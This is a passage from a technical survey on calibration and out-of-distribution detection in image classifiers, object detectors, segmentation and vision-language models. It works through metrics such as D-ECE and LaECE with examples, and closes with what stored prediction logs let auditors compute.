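They then tried to choose detectors for a new network without any OOD images. Their method uses the geometry of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters, to predict a shortlist of about eight detection scores. They trained it on one convolutional design and tested it on another. The gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed choice. This comparison favors the method, since an operator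 would still have to pick one score from the list. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

### Detection that depends on an artefact's colour

A detector can also work for one version of an artefact and fail for another. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions from photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink. AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. One would expect black ink to be easier to detect, since it looks less like what the network had learned to examine.

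They named this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes by players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. They labelled artefacts by colour in 11,355 images from three public datasets and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks covering skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial products. On the skin photographs, AUROC averaged 7.1 points lower for feature-based methods and 1.5 points lower for confidence-based ones when the artefacts differed in colour from the lesions.

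Two checks suggest that colour itself is responsible. Recolouring the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs produced similar drops for most methods. With a network trained to identify enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, the Mahalanobis distance detected small bright squares better than dark ones. When Anthony and colleagues darkened the hearts and retrained the network, the distance detected dark squares better.

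The likely cause is that colour changes tended to fall along directions where the training features vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions less weight, so a large change in colour can increase the distance only slightly. The missed images matter clinically because classification accuracy fell by 20 points with purple ink and by 9 with black.

Randomly varying the colours during training did not reliably help, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to artefact colour narrowed the gap for several methods. Anthony and colleagues found those directions using colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink, a different artefact. The method still required examples of artefacts in several colours, which an operator may not have before deployment.

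## From 2020: object detectors, segmentation and vision-language models

A classifier gives a photograph of a street one label. A driving system also needs the location of each car, bicycle and pedestrian, so it relies on an object detector, which returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a label and a confidence. Calibration as defined for whole images doesn't carry over to this list, for three reasons. The number of boxes varies between photographs. A box can have the correct label but contain only part of the object. And an object that the detector misses has no box, and therefore no confidence to check.

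### When a box counts as correct

The usual measure of how well a box fits is its overlap with the true box, called intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

Suppose a car fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

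Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, defined calibration with precision in place of accuracy. Out of 100 boxes with confidence 0.9, 90 should be correct. They could not use recall, because missed objects have no confidence. Their full definition also requires the match to hold for every class and for boxes of every position and size:

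$$P(M = 1 \mid \hat{P} = p,\ \hat{Y} = y,\ \hat{R} = r) = p$$

where $M = 1$ means that the box is correct and $r$ stands for its position, width and height. Detection ECE (D-ECE) is ordinary ECE with precision instead of accuracy. An analyst can bin the boxes by confidence alone or by position and size as well.

D-ECE depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Küppers and colleagues tested pretrained detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, D-ECE over confidence alone was 19.2% at a threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75. The boxes and their confidences were the same in both cases, but fewer boxes counted as correct at the stricter threshold. A D-ECE figure therefore means little unless the IoU threshold is reported with it.

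Calibration also varied across the image. With another detector, R-FCN, the error grew towards the edges, where a pedestrian stepping into the road first appears. A correction based only on confidence can't fix this. For a third detector, SSD, histogram binning on confidence brought ordinary D-ECE down to 1.3%. But when Küppers and colleagues measured the error with boxes also binned by width and height, it was 11.4% before the correction and still 10.7% after it. A correction that used width and height as inputs lowered it to 4.7%. Using position helped much less. Part of the remaining 4.7% is probably noise, since eight bins each for confidence, width and height divide the boxes among 512 bins.

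Post-processing also affects calibration. A detector first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and post-processing removes the duplicates and weak candidates. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's object probabilities were underconfident before this step and overconfident after it. It also criticises measures that score only the returned boxes, because they ignore how well the detector recognises background.

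### Joining confidence to overlap

An IoU threshold discards information about how well a box fits the object. With a threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.95, and a box with 0.49 counts the same as one on an empty piece of road. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) proposed localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) removed the threshold. Under their metric, LaECE₀, a box with confidence 0.7 should have an expected IoU of 0.7, and a box that matches nothing has an IoU of zero.

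Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, showed that one definition covers both approaches:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(\mathrm{IoU}) \mid \hat{P} = p\big] = p$$

where $\psi$ converts overlap into a degree of correctness. If $\psi$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, the result is the definition behind D-ECE. If $\psi$ leaves the IoU as it is, confidence should equal expected overlap. Something in between is also possible, such as a function that is 0 up to an IoU of 0.5 and then rises steadily to 1.

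Suppose a street photograph shows two cars, a bicycle and a pedestrian, and the detector returns four boxes:

| Box | Label | Confidence | What is there | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | 0.9 | A car | 0.8 |
| 2 | Car | 0.9 | The other car | 0.6 |
| 3 | Bicycle | 0.6 | The bicycle, partly outside the box | 0.4 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.6 | A lamp post | 0 |

The detector misses the real pedestrian. To keep the arithmetic short, put the boxes with confidence 0.9 in one bin and those with 0.6 in another, and ignore the class labels when binning. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, boxes 1 and 2 are correct, so precision is 1 in the first bin and 0 in the second:

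$$\text{D-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|1 - 0.9| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0 - 0.6| = 0.35 .$$

Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the bicycle box correct and reduces D-ECE to 0.10, while raising it to 0.75 makes the second car an error and increases D-ECE to 0.50. LaECE at a threshold of 0.5 compares 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0, which gives 0.40. LaECE₀ compares 0.9 with an average IoU of 0.7, and 0.6 with an average IoU of 0.2, which gives 0.30.

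The missed pedestrian affects none of these figures. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, proposed scores that include missed objects. The simplest adapts the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{QGC} = \sum_{\text{correct boxes}} (1-p)^2 + \sum_{\text{false boxes}} p^2 + N_{\text{missed}}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the correct boxes contribute 0.02 and the false ones 0.72. The pedestrian and the bicycle each add 1 as missed objects, the bicycle because no box overlaps it enough, which brings the total to 2.74. If the detector also missed three more pedestrians at the roadside, this score would rise to 5.74, while D-ECE would stay at 0.35. Like the Brier score, this score mixes calibration with the ability to tell things apart. A detector that can't detect small pedestrians will score badly even if the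 confidences of the boxes it returns are perfectly calibrated.

Kuzucu and colleagues also report the average absolute difference between confidence and IoU for individual boxes. This is stricter than calibration: two boxes with confidence 0.6 and IoUs of 0.3 and 0.9 are calibrated on average, but each is off by 0.3. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that this average difference is never smaller than the calibration error, so training to minimise it is not the same as training to minimise calibration error.

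Overlap is a poor measure of correctness for very small objects. A sideways error of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92 for a box 100 pixels wide, but only 0.43 for one 10 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies the detection of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that correcting confidences after training can't solve this, because the detector has already learned from misleading IoU labels. It replaces IoU with a measure of the distance between boxes that does not depend on their size.

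### A dispute over baselines

Several groups have tried to calibrate detectors by adding a term to the training loss. In *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023), Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan run the detector several times with dropout during training and measure how much each predicted box moves. One loss term penalises the detector when a steady box overlaps the object poorly or an unsteady one overlaps it well, and a second does something similar for the class probabilities. They report lower D-ECE than existing methods on both familiar and shifted images.

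Kuzucu and colleagues argued that comparisons of this kind had been unfair to post-hoc recalibration. They worked mainly with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, and compared it with versions of the same detector trained for calibration, of which Cal-DETR was the strongest. (Their comparison did not include the method of Pathiraja and colleagues.) They found several faults in the usual tests:

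- **Calibration data from the wrong source.** Earlier studies fitted the post-hoc correction on one dataset and tested it on another. On COCO, D-ECE was 12.8% for the uncorrected detector and 8.7% for Cal-DETR. Isotonic regression fitted on a different collection raised it to 14.2%, but the same method fitted on held-out COCO images lowered it to 1.3%.
- **An arbitrary cut-off.** The usual tests computed D-ECE only on boxes with confidence above 0.3. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling at that cut-off and lost to it at all the others.
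- **Undertrained detectors.** On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, the ordinary detector had a D-ECE of 13.8% when trained with settings meant for the much larger COCO. Longer training on larger images cut this to 2.9%, better than Cal-DETR's 4.0% with the same improvements.

They also adapted the post-hoc corrections to detection. Using a separate correction for each class helped, and so did including an offset, which Platt scaling has and temperature scaling lacks. The table gives LaECE₀ in percent. The corrections were fitted on held-out images from COCO or Cityscapes.

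| Test images | Uncorrected | Cal-DETR | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO with artificial distortions | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Everyday objects from another collection | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes with added fog | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

The corrections fitted on clear street scenes still worked in artificial fog. But on everyday objects from another dataset, the post-hoc corrections and Cal-DETR were slightly worse than no correction, which can also happen with classifiers.

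There is strong evidence that post-hoc correction improves calibration on familiar images. Across 14 detectors of different designs, isotonic regression reduced LaECE₀ from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%. But improving one calibration measure can worsen another. When Kuzucu and colleagues tuned Platt scaling for D-ECE, D-ECE fell to 0.9% while LaECE rose from 13.2% to 16.3%. For a correct box with an IoU of 0.6, D-ECE is lowest when the confidence is 1, and LaECE₀ when it is 0.6. Before choosing a correction, an operator therefore has to decide whether the confidence should express that the object exists or how well the box fits it.

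### Objects the detector does not know

When a deer appears on the road, a detector trained to detect only cars, bicycles and pedestrians can fail in two ways. It may draw a box around the deer and label it a pedestrian, or it may return no box, so the planning software treats the road as empty.

The second failure comes from the way many detectors compute confidence. Popordanoska and colleagues note that detectors often use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class instead of a softmax, since a person and a bicycle can occupy the same part of an image. These probabilities need not sum to one, so all of them can be low for the deer. But a candidate box with low scores for every class looks like background, so post-processing deletes it.

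An OOD score such as energy can be computed for each returned box, so it can catch unknown objects that the detector mislabels but not those it ignores. Suppose a detector not trained on deer encounters 100 of them, labels 40 as pedestrians and ignores 60. A score that flags 36 of the 40 boxes detects 90% of the mislabelled deer but only 36% of all the deer. A benchmark that scores only the returned boxes would report 90%. To measure the 36%, it also needs ground-truth boxes around the unknown objects.

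Oksuz and colleagues had already criticised the field in 2023 for testing OOD detection improperly and for using calibration measures that ignored the quality of the boxes. Labelling whole images as OOD is also a problem because they can contain familiar objects. Many supposedly unfamiliar photographs in classification benchmarks turned out to contain them, and street scenes are even more crowded. If a benchmark marks a whole photograph as OOD because it contains a deer, a correct box around a parked car in that photograph counts as a mistake.

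*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for image classifiers. Its boxes are ranges of values inside the network, not regions of a photograph. The method groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. These quantities include the final features and, for each filter in the monitored convolutional layers, its smallest and largest response and the share of the image where it is active. For a new image, the simplest score counts how many quantities fall outside the ranges of each cluster in the predicted class, then takes the lowest count. If the class has two clusters and the image falls outside 12 ranges of one and 5 of the other, the score is 5.

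The summary takes less space than the stored features that a nearest-neighbour score needs, and an operator can update it by widening the ranges. A single unusual training image also widens them, so Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies. One could also use ranges to score the features of each box from a detector, but a deer that the detector missed would still have no box to score.

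### Segmentation: a confidence for every pixel

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. The simplest definition of calibration treats each pixel as a separate prediction, so 80% of the pixels with confidence 0.8 should have the right label. Unlike a detector, the model can't leave an object out, because it gives every pixel a label and a confidence.

Large areas of road, sky and buildings dominate an image's ECE, which averages over pixels, so an error on a small obstacle barely changes it. An obstacle of 40 by 40 pixels takes up less than 0.1% of an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. If the model labels the whole obstacle "road" with confidence 0.99, the image's ECE rises by less than 0.1 percentage points. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be right or wrong together, so a million pixels from one photograph provide far less evidence than a million separate photographs. Bootstrap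 intervals should therefore be based on resampling whole images.

The same arithmetic makes pixel-level OOD detection difficult. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal pixels, the model would flag about 105,000 normal pixels in this image, 65 times the number of pixels in the obstacle. Benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan test whether a model marks unexpected objects in street scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores whole obstacles as well as pixels, which is closer to what a driver needs, because missing a small obstacle entirely is worse than misjudging the outline of a large one.

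Instance segmentation combines the two tasks by giving each object its own mask, confidence and label. IoU applies to masks as well as boxes, so an analyst can calibrate confidence against mask overlap. Kuzucu and colleagues did this on LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare. For Mask R-CNN, isotonic regression lowered LaECE₀ from 25.5% to 17.6% for masks and from 25.2% to 17.1% for boxes. Both remained about twice the corrected figures on COCO, probably because rare classes have few examples for fitting a correction.

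### Models that match images to text

CLIP and similar models don't have a fixed last layer with one output per class. One network turns the photograph into a vector $\mathbf{v}$, and another turns a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a car", into a vector $\mathbf{u}_k$. The model compares them by the cosine of the angle between them and applies a softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\tau \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_j)}}$$

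Here $\tau$ multiplies the similarities, so it is the inverse of the temperature in temperature scaling. With $\tau = 100$, small differences in similarity become large differences in probability. Suppose a photograph of a deer has similarities of 0.22 with "car", 0.20 with "bicycle" and 0.19 with "pedestrian". The confidence in "car" is then 0.84. If the operator adds "a photo of a deer" to the list, with a similarity of 0.29, the probability of "deer" is above 0.99.

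The operator of a vision-language model can set its classes by writing a list of texts, without retraining the model. Semantic shift therefore depends on that list as much as on the training data. The softmax still can't reject an animal that isn't on the list.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, measured CLIP's zero-shot calibration (without any further training) on 11 datasets, splitting each dataset's classes into two groups. Average ECE was 3.6% on one group and 4.4% on the other, which is respectable for an uncorrected model. ECE ranged from 1.5% on ImageNet to 9.1% on satellite images. On one group of aircraft types, CLIP was right only 28% of the time, but its ECE was 3.0% because its confidence was also low.

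### What prompt tuning does to calibration

Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors learned from labelled images, while CLIP's two networks stay fixed. Sharifdeen and colleagues split the classes into two groups, tuned on the first with 16 images per class, and tested on both. The tuned model tended to be underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on the new ones. With CoOp, an early tuning method, ECE on the new classes rose from 4.4% to 12.5% and accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.3%.

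To counter both errors, they added two terms to the loss. The first rewards margins that are large on average and similar across images, where the margin is the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit. The second keeps the average and spread of the class-text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. The table gives average ECE in percent for three tuning methods.

| Tuning method | Tuned classes: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Added loss terms | New classes: uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Added loss terms |
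|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35 | 2.96 | 2.93 | 12.45 | 9.45 | 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 5.76 | 7.28 | 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02 | 8.79 | 5.47 | 3.71 | 5.18 | 3.33 |

For CoOp and MaPLe, the added terms were only slightly better than temperature scaling on the tuned classes, and the larger gains were on the new classes. Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the new classes for MaPLe and KgCoOp, possibly because the models were underconfident on the tuned classes, so the fitted temperature raised confidence on the new classes too.

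Prompt tuning doesn't always harm calibration. KgCoOp is an exception, with a lower ECE on new classes than the original CLIP even before correction. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the accuracies that Sharifdeen and colleagues list with and without temperature scaling differ by up to two points. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the figures must come from separate training runs.

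The second loss term seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration on new classes. With MaPLe, on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ECE on new classes averaged 6.1% without either term, 6.2% with the margin term alone and 4.5% with both. (The paper gives 5.1% for the margin term alone, but its ten individual figures average 6.2%.) The margin term can do harm when the top class is wrong, because it widens the gap in favour of the wrong answer.

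### Models that answer in words

Other vision-language models take a photograph and a question and write an answer. They produce text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step a softmax gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid \text{image, question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, \text{image, question})$$

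This is the probability of a particular wording, not the probability that the answer is right. If the model gives 0.5 to "car", 0.3 to "automobile" and 0.1 to "a car", no single wording has a probability above 0.5, although the three mean the same thing and total 0.9. Questions with fixed short answers avoid the problem. For a yes-or-no question, an analyst can divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" and treat the result like the output of a two-class classifier.

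Another option is to ask the model for its confidence. The standard prompt of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, requires an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The model writes this number as text, so it may not match the token probabilities, but an analyst can still plot it in a reliability diagram. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), the leading models at the benchmark's release were systematically overconfident. Only 13% of the questions required a diagram or figure, so this is mostly evidence about text. The models are also now old.

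A third way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree. This doesn't require token probabilities or a stated confidence, but it takes more computation.

### Familiar objects in unusual settings

OOD tests are hard to design for these models because they learned from enormous datasets that outsiders usually can't inspect. Researchers can seldom say that a model has never seen a deer, for example. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests unusual examples of common classes, either objects that have little to do with the main subject of the photograph or objects in an atypical form.

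The benchmark was built using CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that match images to text. A photograph and an object it contained became a candidate pair if either model gave them a very low matching score. Pairs flagged by both models formed the hard set, and those flagged by only one formed the simple set. People then checked the pairs. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

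| Model | Ordinary examples | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 |

Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set from 63.5% to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%. Counting was harder than recognition, and GPT-4o counted objects correctly in only 48% of ordinary cases and 36% of hard ones.

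The benchmark measures accuracy and doesn't test whether a model can recognize an unusual example or becomes less confident when it sees one. The label "out-of-distribution" is also open to question, because a low matching score from CLIP may mean only that the object is small or half hidden. Replacing the two scoring models with others changed the tested models' accuracy by about two points at most, so the selection doesn't depend on CLIP alone, but all the replacements were also trained to match images with text. The tested models are from GPT-4o's generation, well behind those of late 2026.

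### Visual errors in the models of late 2026

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple questions, and most of the remaining mistakes are visual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of several coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and variant. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

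Accuracy fell roughly as much as it would if the errors were scattered across families. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right 89% of the time. If the errors had all fallen in the same few families, the consistent score would have stayed near 97%. The best models also got at least one answer right in every family. Asking questions like these again would often expose a mistake, so agreement between repeated answers should be a useful sign of confidence. However, Kelly and colleagues chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates may not apply to ordinary photographs.

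Models fail more consistently on harder visual questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models three times each on 2,876 items. All eight failed in every run on 16% of the items, and on 62% of those that involved counting. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and ranked first outright in 11 of the benchmark's 21 visual abilities. If a model gives the same wrong count each time, its consistency can be mistaken for confidence.

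Comparing different models may not solve this either. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause, and 53% were errors of perception, such as misjudging an object's size or the direction it faces. On tasks where at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason. Ensembles lower their confidence only where their members disagree, so if the members all misjudge a distance in the same way, the ensemble could return a confident wrong answer.

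## Stored model outputs: what each kind of record allows an auditor to compute

An auditor usually checks whether a model's confident answers were right after the model has given them, so the audit depends on what the system saved. Those records are often enough. For example, an auditor can compute expected calibration error (ECE) from the model's confidence and the true label for each image, without the image itself. For other questions, the auditor needs more data, and can't recover numbers the system didn't save without the images and the exact version of the model.

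### From a bare decision to the image

The table runs from the poorest record to the richest. Each row lists what becomes possible in addition to everything above it.

| Record for each image | Measures (need true labels) | Corrections (need true labels to fit) | OOD scores (need no true labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Accuracy, errors by class | None | None |
| Label and confidence | Top-label ECE, reliability diagram, risk-coverage curve | Binning, isotonic regression or Platt scaling of the confidence | MSP |
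| All probabilities | Classwise and full calibration, Brier score over all classes, log loss, coverage of conformal sets | Temperature, vector and matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | Entropy, ODIN's high-temperature score without the pixel change |
| Logits | Nothing new | Energy-based scaling | Maximum logit, energy |
| Features | Nothing new | Density-aware calibration | Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours, ReAct, ViM |
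| Image, with the model | Any measure, using labels that people add later | Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, retraining | ODIN in full, scores from earlier layers |

The feature-based scores also require reference material, such as the last layer's weights or the features of training images. OOD scores can be computed without knowing an image's true class, but computing their AUROC or FPR95 requires knowing which images were OOD.

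With more than two classes, a label and its confidence are not enough for temperature scaling. Suppose one image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A log of confidences records 0.60 for both, but a temperature of 2 lowers the first image's confidence to 0.52 and the second's to 0.46. An auditor with only the confidences can still fit a curve from confidence to accuracy, but it will give both images the same adjusted confidence.

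### What the softmax removes

Going from logits to probabilities loses exactly one number per image, the overall level of the logits. If $E(x)$ is the energy, the logarithm of each probability is

$$\log p_k(x) = z_k(x) + E(x).$$

An auditor might hope to treat these log-probabilities as logits and compute the energy from them. The result is always zero:

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\log p_k(x)} = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x) = -\log 1 = 0.$$

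An auditor cannot compute energy from log-probabilities alone. The logits (3, 1, 0) and (−7, −9, −10) have energies of −3.17 and 6.83, but both give log-probabilities of −0.17, −2.17 and −3.17. The auditor cannot recover the maximum logit from them either. The largest log-probability is the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so it ranks images exactly as MSP does.

If the system saves the energy, one extra number per prediction, along with the probabilities, an auditor can recover the logits by subtracting the energy from each log-probability. Temperature scaling works equally well on the probabilities alone because it doesn't depend on the logits' overall level.

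### Rounding, short lists and selective logs

Rounding confidences does the most damage near 0 and 1. In a log with two decimals, 0.996 and 0.99999 both appear as 1.00. This hardly affects ECE, because no confidence moves by more than 0.005, but it erases the order among the most confident labels. A system that accepts only those labels depends on that order.

Small probabilities become zero when stored, and the log loss is infinite if this happens to the true class. Kull and colleagues replaced zeros with about $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, close to the smallest number their software could use, which reduces the infinite loss to 708. In a test set of 10,000 images, one such image still raises the average log loss by 0.07 and can also raise a fitted temperature.

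Rounding loses less information from logits than from probabilities. A 16-bit number stores a logit between 8 and 16 to within 0.004, so rounding two logits changes the ratio of their probabilities by less than 1%. The same format has no value between about 0.9995 and 1, so many highly confident predictions end up with the same stored probability.

Some systems save only the five most probable classes. An auditor can still compute top-label ECE exactly, but can't compute log loss when the true class is missing from the list, and can only estimate the effect of temperature scaling. Suppose a model with 1,000 classes has top probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, which leaves 0.02 for the other 995 classes. At a temperature of 2, the top-label confidence is 0.49 if the whole remainder belongs to one class and 0.15 if it is split equally among all 995.

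Logging only uncertain cases is worse, because the resulting audit can look complete. An engineer may reasonably want to keep the images that troubled the model. Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images:

- 9,000 have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90.
- 1,000 have confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60.

ECE is 0.045. If the system logs only images with confidence below 0.70, the auditor finds an ECE of zero and sees 400 of the 1,300 errors. The log also omits every unfamiliar object that the model labelled with high confidence.

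A random sample of the confident cases fixes this if the log records the sampling rate. If the system keeps 10% of them, the auditor has 900 images and gives each a weight of 10. The standard error of their accuracy is then about 0.01, small enough to detect a gap of 0.05. With a 1% sample, the standard error would be about 0.03, and the auditor could easily miss the gap.

### What complete records cost

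For a classifier, it is usually practical to store everything except the input images. At two bytes per number, a million images require 4 MB for a label and a confidence each, 2 GB for 1,000 logits each, and about 4 GB for the 2,048 features of a 50-layer ResNet. The images themselves would take about 150 GB as uncompressed colour at 224 by 224 pixels, and images of patients or passers-by raise privacy problems that logits mostly avoid. A camera recording 30 frames a second takes a little over nine hours to produce a million frames, or 2 GB of logits, so even a car could keep its logits for a long time.

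Segmentation models output logits for every pixel. With 20 classes, the logits for one image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels take 84 MB, or 84 TB per million images. An operator therefore has to choose what to save, for instance the label and confidence of every pixel, plus the full logits for a random sample of images.

The difficult part of logging an object detector's output is choosing which boxes to save. If the detector misses a deer and the log holds only the boxes that survived post-processing, an auditor can't tell whether the deer had a weak candidate box or none at all. Saving the candidate boxes for a random sample of frames would let the auditor check this in those frames.

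### How prediction files became a research resource

Researchers can test a new correction without training a network if they have an existing network's outputs on held-out and test images, along with the true labels. Kull and colleagues released such files for image networks in 2019, and *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes them as ubiquitous in the evaluation of post-hoc methods.

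Shared files also make comparisons fairer because every method starts from identical predictions. Sharifdeen and colleagues' comparison of prompt-tuning methods lacked this safeguard, since it seems to have used separate training runs.

Stored outputs become less representative of current networks over time. The 2019 networks were mostly overconfident, so a method could do well on them just by lowering confidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found underconfidence in newer networks. On ImageNet, a ConvNeXt with 86.2% accuracy was underconfident, with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of only 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

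The underconfidence helped on distorted images. As distortion increased, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which brought the two closer together and lowered ECE. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removed this benefit. For EVA, a newer transformer, it raised ECE by 1.8 points at the second most severe level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the most severe. These results did not fully hold for medical images. After fine-tuning on four kinds of medical image, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, and distorting skin photographs raised ECE in the newer networks too.

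The accompanying release, *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025), contains logits and true labels for ImageNet, two shifted versions of it, the four medical collections and the distorted skin photographs. With this data, anyone can recheck most of these results without a GPU. The listed datasets don't include the distorted ImageNet images, so repeating that test requires running the networks again. An auditor can also compute the energy score from the logits, but can't test how well it detects objects from unknown classes, because the files include none.

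For *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv ran 523 ImageNet classifiers from two open libraries instead of using public outputs, and they published their code. Nearly everything they measured needs only probabilities and true labels. Monte Carlo dropout needs more because it sends each image through the network repeatedly. It also made correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart.

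A collection of this size can test claims first based on a handful of networks, such as Guo and colleagues' finding that larger networks were worse calibrated. Across all 523 classifiers, ECE had almost no correlation with either size or accuracy. Within a family of similar designs, the correlation was often strong, but positive in some families and negative in others, which may be why smaller studies disagreed.

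The best classifiers in the collection were vision transformers with particular training recipes. One of them could label 47% of ImageNet images with 99% accuracy if it rejected the rest. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, couldn't reach 95% accuracy no matter how many images it rejected. Of the training methods tested, distillation (training on another network's outputs) most improved calibration and the ranking of correct labels above incorrect ones.

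Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling usually improved this ranking, although practitioners use it only to correct confidence. Scaling can change the ranking because images with equal confidence may no longer tie afterward, as happens to the two images at 0.60 when the temperature is 2. In the study, however, the ranking improved mostly for models with a fitted temperature below 1 and tended to get worse for those above 1.

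In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023), the same researchers tested 525 classifiers on objects from unknown classes. Distillation again helped, and more accurate classifiers tended to detect these objects better. Krumpl and colleagues later found that the relationship between accuracy and detection disappears at higher accuracies, at least among 50-layer ResNets.

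### CalArena

CalArena is the largest collection of stored predictions for comparing post-hoc corrections. It has nearly 2,000 experiments, each of which pairs one model with one dataset and supplies predictions for fitting a correction and for testing it. Most of the experiments use tabular data, such as medical or financial records. The original predictions fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the selection that Berta and colleagues republished takes 1.71 GB. A researcher can enter a new method by writing one function that fits it to probabilities and labels and another that applies it.

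Berta and colleagues rank corrections by how much they improve a proper score, mainly the Brier score:

$$\text{improvement} = \text{Brier score before} - \text{Brier score after}.$$

The difference between the Brier scores before and after correction is more informative about calibration than a single Brier score, which also includes refinement loss. A correction uses only the model's probabilities, so it can't reduce refinement loss, and any improvement must come from better calibration. If the correction discards information, refinement loss rises and the improvement shrinks.

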